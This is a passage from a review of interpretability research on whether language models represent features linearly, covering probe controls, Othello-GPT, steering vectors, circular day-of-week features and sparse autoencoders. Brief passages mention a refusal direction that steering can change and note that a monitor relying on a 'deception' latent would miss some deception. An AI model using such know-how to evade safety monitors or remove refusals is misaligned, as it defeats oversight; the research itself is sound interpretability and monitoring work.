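Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. They distinguish linear storage from linear reading, which researchers often treat as one claim. Linear storage means the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Linear reading means a linear probe can recover each strength to within a fixed error.

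If the decoder can be non-linear, results from 2006 show that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough to represent *m* features when *k* are active at once. If the decoder must also be linear, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues proved that nearly that many are necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is possible on a large scale. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed with a non-linear decoder and quadruples those needed with a linear one.

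The square comes from interference between features. If *k* features are active and the total error must stay below *ε*, it is enough for each feature to disturb a given probe by less than *ε*/*k*. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so *d* has to grow with the square of *k*. Giving each probe a threshold and an activation function, as an ordinary unit has, does not substantially change the result. However, the bounds guarantee accuracy for every combination of features. In typical combinations, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so a network might need fewer dimensions if occasional errors are acceptable.

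Garg and colleagues also show that feature directions need not be close to perpendicular. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is 0.8. The probes (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) still read both features without interference, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. A text about a happy cat gives the activation (1.8, 0.6), and both probes read 1. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction that stores it, and an experimenter who steers with a probe may change other features too.

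The toy models and capacity results show that superposition can work, but not that language models use it. In the toy models, the researchers knew what the features were and how often each occurred. For a real language model, *m* and *k* are unknown, and the activations might not be sums of feature directions. Estimating *m* and *k*, or testing whether the activations are such sums, requires a way to find the features from the activations.

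## Probing and steering tests of linear features

The most direct way to look for a feature is to choose it in advance and train a linear probe to predict it from the activations. These probes are often accurate, but some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the network represents.

### What a probe's accuracy means

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising the label for each word.

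| Probe | Parts of speech (% correct) | Random labels (% correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large non-linear probe learned the random labels almost as well. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the gap between real and random labels was smaller on the first layer (26.0 points against 31.4).

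A probe's score on random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether it does, after a probe that looked highly selective on another test scored 74.48 per cent on random labels. A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

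None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model's word predictions change. It found that a property can be easy to probe without mattering to those predictions. A linear probe can also miss information that is present in another form. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

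### The Othello board

The best-known test of the linear hypothesis uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

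Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network seemed to use a feature that no linear probe could read well, which looked like a clear counterexample to the linear hypothesis.

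Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels for the linear probes, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so what matters is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With the new labels, the probes' accuracy rose from between 62 and 75 per cent, depending on the layer, to between 91 and 99.6 per cent. It reached 99 per cent halfway through the network.

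The labels matter because a linear probe cannot tell whether a disc is black from only whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that reads these two values can only compute *a* · *m* + *b* · *t* + *c* and check the sign. The results for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, as do the results for the two white cases. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. A non-linear probe can combine *m* and *t* correctly.

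The linear probes for colour could still identify empty squares. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent, close to what the better linear probes achieved.

Nanda and colleagues also used their directions to edit the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. The original editing method reduced this to 0.12 and simple addition to 0.10. When the edit erased a disc instead, addition averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the original method. Late in the game, however, the model's predictions of legal moves often settled in an earlier layer than the one where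 the full board became readable, so it probably has ways to find legal moves without the full board.

Others have found the same structure. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of 90.8 to 99.5 per cent with the new labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features.

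The first study had refuted only the claim that Othello-GPT represents "black" and "white" as directions. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their example is a network that calculates gravity and has a unit equal to the square of a distance. One can call that unit a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Defenders of the linear hypothesis could explain away almost any failed probe by relabeling features in this way. But the new labels for Othello also led to a prediction that could have failed, that adding the new directions would change the model's moves in a specific way.

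### Sentiment, truth, refusal, place and time

Researchers have reported linear directions for many features of ordinary language. In a 2024 study, Tigges and co-workers found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from LLaMA 2 and Pythia models. The probes improved with depth until about halfway through the layers. Marks and Tegmark found that activations for true and false statements separate linearly, most clearly in intermediate layers. Arditi and co-workers found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

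The probes for place and time show that the information is linearly readable, but a linear probe can also read a quantity that a model represents along a curve, as the theory of how models represent years predicts. Intervening on the refusal direction changes what a model does, which is better evidence that the model uses it. But Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several structures involved in refusal, spread over different layers and components.

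Although Park and colleagues' theorem covers only the last layer, probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, for example, Agarwal and colleagues got their best results for truthfulness, refusal, flattery and several other behaviours at the 15th layer. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why the middle layers work best.

### Steering that works only on average

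If a behaviour has a single direction, adding that direction should change the behaviour in a similar way for every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why it often does not. It studies contrastive activation addition, which takes pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations to get a steering vector. The experiments tested a chat version of LLaMA 2 on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

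For many behaviours, steering works on average but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. For example, if a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 3 points for seven prompts out of ten and lowers it by 2 points for the other three, the average effect is still +1.5 points. Tan and co-workers had earlier found that some behaviours could not be steered at all and that vectors often stopped working when the wording of the prompt changed. Strong steering can also make the model's text worse.

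Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. When the differences point in dissimilar directions, the problem resembles the one with word-vector offsets, which can scatter widely around their average direction. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with each behaviour having one true direction.

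The study attributes the failures to behaviours that a straight line cannot capture well. They could also occur because a set of questions mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. Unreliable steering is therefore evidence against a single direction for the whole set, but it does not show what shape the representation has.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) raised a more specific challenge in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In some groups, the activations for the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

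If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the circle places day *k* at the point

(cos(360° · *k*/7), sin(360° · *k*/7)).

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Moving forward one day means rotating by 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and three more days add 154.3 degrees, which gives 411.4 degrees. This is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday.

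Equal steps along a single direction cannot represent the cycle of days of the week. If the same step *s* led from each day to the next, seven steps would lead back to Monday, so 7*s* = 0 and all the days would lie at the same point. The same argument holds in any number of dimensions, so "the next day" cannot be a constant offset like the one from "king" to "queen". The first coordinate of the circle does not identify the day either, because Tuesday and Sunday share the value 0.62. A model could still give each day its own direction and memorise the answers, so experiments are needed to show that it uses a circle.

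Engels and colleagues defined a truly multi-dimensional feature as one whose space cannot be rotated so that it splits into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they might be two separate features. On a score based on this definition, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

They then tested whether models use the circle, with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, where guessing would give about seven, so the circle alone does not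 enable a model to add days.

### Addition without rotation

A model that can add days may not do so by rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 92 per cent of their weekday questions and 82 per cent of their month questions correctly when the interval was no longer than one cycle. The circle appeared at the word for the day or month in the question. At the end of the prompt, the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but the researchers found no reliable circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

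Instead, the model adds ordinary numbers. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model usually produced the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, and never a month. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February". The earlier interventions are compatible with this, because moving a point on the circle changes which day the model takes as its input, whatever method it then uses to add.

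### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, proposed that steering should follow the shape of the representation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged its layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a simple manifold, a shape that may bend through activation space. The table shows how distances between activations correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities.

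| Questions about | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answers on the way. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes favoured unrelated words. On a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The curve matters only for intermediate values, because both paths end at the same point.

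Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the parts of the curve between the days mean anything. When they steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the earlier result was smooth because the steering was close to the output.

The gaps between days might have represented the time of day, since Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in another direction changed it by one to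 two hours. Activations from about 33,000 pieces of web text also formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context caused in all the days alike.

Gupta and colleagues describe the days of the week as seven spokes. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one spoke instead of around the ring. On this account, each day has a direction from the centre and the distance along it reflects confidence, which is close to what the linear hypothesis describes. The researchers studied only these days, which are discrete categories, so the results may differ for something continuous, such as colour.

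### Helices and onions

Numbers are a stronger counterexample in language models than weekdays are. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a helix. The helix combines a straight component that grows with the number and a circular component that repeats. On a circle that repeats every ten, 37 and 47 share a point because they have the same last digit, but they differ along the straight component.

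Feucht and colleagues found circular features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the mechanism Llama 3.1 8B uses to do addition with months and weekdays. Moving the model's activations around these circles changed its answers as predicted, although the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. The model therefore appears to compute with features that need at least two dimensions.

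"Onion" codes depart further from the theory. In 2024, Csordás and co-workers found them in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence. These networks store an item's position in the sequence by the size of its contribution rather than its direction, so the positions form layers like those of an onion. For example, the letter A might add 1 along a certain direction when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. Both contributions lie along the same line, so no separate direction stands for "first" or "second". This is a clear exception to the claim that all networks represent all features as directions, but it comes from small recurrent networks, not transformers.

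### Does a circle refute the theory or widen it?

Engels and colleagues separate the hypothesis's claim that every feature lies along a line from its claim that an activation is a sum of a few such features. They reject only the first claim. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so they call their features linear in one sense and non-linear in another. In their revised hypothesis, activations are sums of features that may each occupy several dimensions.

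The revised version allows circles and helices but not onion codes, so evidence could still refute it. It also needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because any seven points fit into a flat space of six dimensions. The circle of weekdays would meet such a limit, since it needs only two. But the revised version loses some of the practical appeal of the original, in which one number would measure a feature and one vector would change it.

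Whether the days count as linearly represented also depends on which feature is tested. On the ideal circle, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from every other day, so "is it Monday?" is a linear feature even though "which day is it?" is not.

### A claim that is hard to test

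In 2024, Smith distinguished the strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear) from the weak form (some are). Circles, helices and onion codes count against the strong form. The weak form has ample support, but no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one feature does not apply to another, even if both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" may compare "king" with "queen", while another looks for bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence from one model may not apply to its successor either.

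The hypothesis has nevertheless become very popular. Lee and colleagues found two new papers that used its name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Among the selected papers they classified, 11 offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples and two apply statistical tests. Nearly 40 assume the hypothesis to justify a method, such as linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. The observations in those papers remain valid even if the assumption is wrong, but researchers who never try a non-linear method cannot know whether it would have worked better.

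Each of the narrower claims that Lee and colleagues propose instead can be falsified, but a list of them would not explain why some features are linear and others are not. Merullo and co-workers come closer to an explanation by studying how often related words appear together. They tested whether a linear formula, *W* · **h** + *b*, could turn a model's activation for a country, for example, into its activation for the capital. This test is looser than requiring a constant offset, because *W* can also rotate and stretch the activation, so a rotation by three days would pass.

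The formula worked for capitals but not for the rarer pairs of companies and chief executives. Hernandez and co-workers had earlier found that models recall both kinds of fact well, so a lack of knowledge alone does not explain the failure. A rule that frequent pairs become linear and rare ones do not would be broadly useful, and it can be tested. So far the evidence for it is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues note that other factors may also matter.

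## Sparse autoencoders compared with controls and baselines

Probing and steering usually start from a feature that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds directions in a layer's activations without being given a list of features. Its early users hoped that these directions would be the true parts of the network being studied, which single units had turned out not to be.

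### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes superposition, and treats each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. The encoder reads an activation vector **h** and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary, which researchers call a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

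**z** = ReLU(*E* · **h** + **e**)

**ĥ** = *D* · **z** + **d**

Here **z** is the list of strengths, the columns of *D* are the latents' directions, and training sets *E*, *D*, **e** and **d** to minimise

loss = |**h** − **ĥ**|² + *λ* · (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions, and let between 80 and 320 of them be active at a time.

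Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild it exactly from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first two directions and 0.5 for the third, so training favours using the third alone.

The penalty also makes strengths too small. In this example the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, because the slightly lower strength reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and set any strength below it to zero.

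Barez and colleagues list several ways the method fails. Some latents never activate, and these "dead" latents can take up 10 to 50 per cent of a badly tuned dictionary. Others duplicate one another. Better training reduces both problems, but three others have been harder to fix: results that depend on the random starting point, general latents that split into narrower ones, and latents that fail to activate when they should.

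### First results

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and co-workers, applied the method to small language models. In Pythia-70M, for example, they found a latent for words beginning with "w". Barez and colleagues credit this paper and a 2023 study by Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic with showing that latents are less polysemantic than units.

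In 2024, Templeton and co-workers at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its activation, the model's answers shifted to the subject of the bridge. According to Lee and colleagues, Templeton's team also found latents for security flaws in code, flattery and deception.

The intervention supports the claim that one such direction exists, but researchers hoped for much more from the method. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and a complete list might let researchers check that a model never lies. To provide such a list, the latents would have to be the same in every training run, cover every feature, and not split into smaller features.

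### How latents get their labels

Training does not label an autoencoder's latents, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate each latent most, ask a language model what they have in common, and test its description on other passages. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top passages for each latent. A separate copy of the model then used only the resulting label to predict whether each of 100 passages, half of which did, activated the latent. For one common type of autoencoder, 90 per cent of the predictions were correct on average.

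The labels still come from the examples that activate a latent most strongly, as did the labels that people gave to units in scene classifiers after looking at 60 images. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, report that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. The scoring improves on the earlier practice because the test passages activate the latent at varying strengths, so a label that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

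However, half of the test passages activate the latent, while far fewer passages in ordinary text do, so the score doesn't account for rarity, the same problem as with the monarch butterfly unit. If only one passage in 100 activates a latent, a label that correctly classifies 90% of both activating and non-activating passages will produce about 11 false alarms for every correct detection.

Averaging scores over a random sample of latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that it gives a latent that rarely activates the same weight as one that activates all the time. A few very active latents that nobody can interpret will hardly lower the average, even if they account for much of what the autoencoder does. Smith and colleagues therefore weighted each score by how often the latent activates.

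### Networks with random weights

A good label does not show that the model learned the feature in training. In 2018, Adebayo and co-workers raised a similar doubt about saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to influence an image classifier's answer. They found that some methods produced much the same maps for trained networks as for networks with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then gave a language model each latent's label and asked whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated that latent.

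In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Language itself may explain the overlap. Any particular word is rare, and a random network still responds to it consistently, so an autoencoder can find a latent for it that a language model can easily label.

The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded mostly to one word or a few. Labels also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models. Bricken and co-workers had already run such a control on a one-layer model in 2023, and there the scores did differ between the trained and random networks. In a 2024 study of chess, Karvonen and co-workers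 found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

These results are a reason to doubt average label scores as evidence of learning, but not to dismiss every latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, distinguished a trained network from a random one by training autoencoders from many random starting points and checking which latents reappeared. A large share reappeared in nearly every run on a trained GPT-2, but that share was much smaller on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though many of the labels there still scored well.

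### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

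The comparison with ordinary autoencoders used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In the editing test, a change succeeds if, for example, it makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The type of autoencoder and the number of active latents vary between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

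| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Classifying with the best single latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The classification test barely distinguishes learned directions from random ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. For editing and reconstruction, only the soft-frozen version comes close to full training, and it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder could learn a great deal.

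Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, which rose to 99.9 per cent when all the directions were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

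### Repeat runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different latents, though they should find the same ones if latents were a network's true parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder directions and between the decoder directions. The runs shared 42 per cent of their latents in Pythia 160M and only 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 latents.

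Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, so a researcher who had trained only one autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the latent.

The number of latents that recur depends on the design. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and fewer of other types. They matched latents only by decoder direction.

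| Type (average number of active latents) | Explained variance | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty (62) | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (64) | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types of sparse autoencoder that reconstruct activations better also have less repeatable latents. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8 per cent of TopK latents were still unstable after training on 10 billion words and word fragments.

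The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. The labels for unstable latents also tended to describe surface features. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable latents.

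Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces, although their individual directions differ. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another a rotated set that includes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). That direction matches none of the first three, since its cosine with each is 0.58, but both sets span the same space. In artificial data, features that the researchers confined to a plane behaved this way, while other features recurred almost every time.

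This suggests that the autoencoder finds a real region of activation space but chooses the axes within it arbitrarily. But the region is large, since the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space. A random direction would on average have around 60 per cent of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. The artificial data also show that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

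Other work from 2026 makes this instability easier to manage. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most and trained briefly again. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as before. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used six measurements from a single run to predict which latents would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a method that used only activation frequency. Unexpectedly, latents with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

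Stability also depended heavily on how many latents were active at a time. In Pythia-70M, 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, but only 3 per cent with 256. The layer has just 512 dimensions, so having 256 active was hardly sparse, and most latents in that setting were dead or nearly dead.

Standard scores do not reveal this kind of instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on less data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched those of the reference, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million.

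### Latents that split or fail to activate

A latent can recur in every run and still be misleading if the training objective rewards the same distortion each time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a distortion in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S well, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

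The researchers call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Rebuilding the activation for "short" from two separate latents takes strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so the autoencoder learns the merged latent and turns off the general "starts with S" latent for that word.

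Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the merged information. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. None of the autoencoders detected first letters as well as a linear probe.

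Treating a latent's label as a fact about what it detects is an old mistake. "Starts with S" describes nearly everything that activates the latent, but the latent also misses some S-words, and the label doesn't show which ones. If a latent labelled "deception" has similar gaps, a monitor that relies on it will miss some deception, and people won't be able to tell from the latent's top examples.

Splitting is less harmful. Bricken and co-workers found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three easily understood latents in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. But the list of parts then depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

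### No canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would yield a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, researchers inserted latents from larger ones into them, using autoencoders for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some of the inserted latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others made it worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionaries already contained.

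To test whether latents are indivisible, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries favour such combinations for the same reason that they favour absorption. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so a sparse autoencoder with enough latents will learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

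These results refute the claim that current sparse autoencoders find a network's unique and indivisible parts, though such parts may still exist. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task, which is a much more modest use of the method.

Some researchers have tried to repair the method instead. Matryoshka autoencoders train small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that general latents have to work without more specific latents. Smith and colleagues considered them a promising advance in dealing with both absorption and combined latents. But on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, they were among the three types of autoencoder that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions.

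Barez and colleagues describe a more radical fix from 2026, in which Miller and co-workers trained a language model together with its autoencoder and kept the decoder directions perpendicular. Each activation then has only one possible description in terms of latents, but that description applies to the altered model, not to the one researchers originally wanted to understand.

### Comparisons with simple probes

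Latents could be useful even if they are not a network's true parts. Smith and colleagues tested their usefulness on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, then tested them on other collections of requests and on jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few latents to work better on the new data because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

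An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on new requests unlike those in training. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on requests like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

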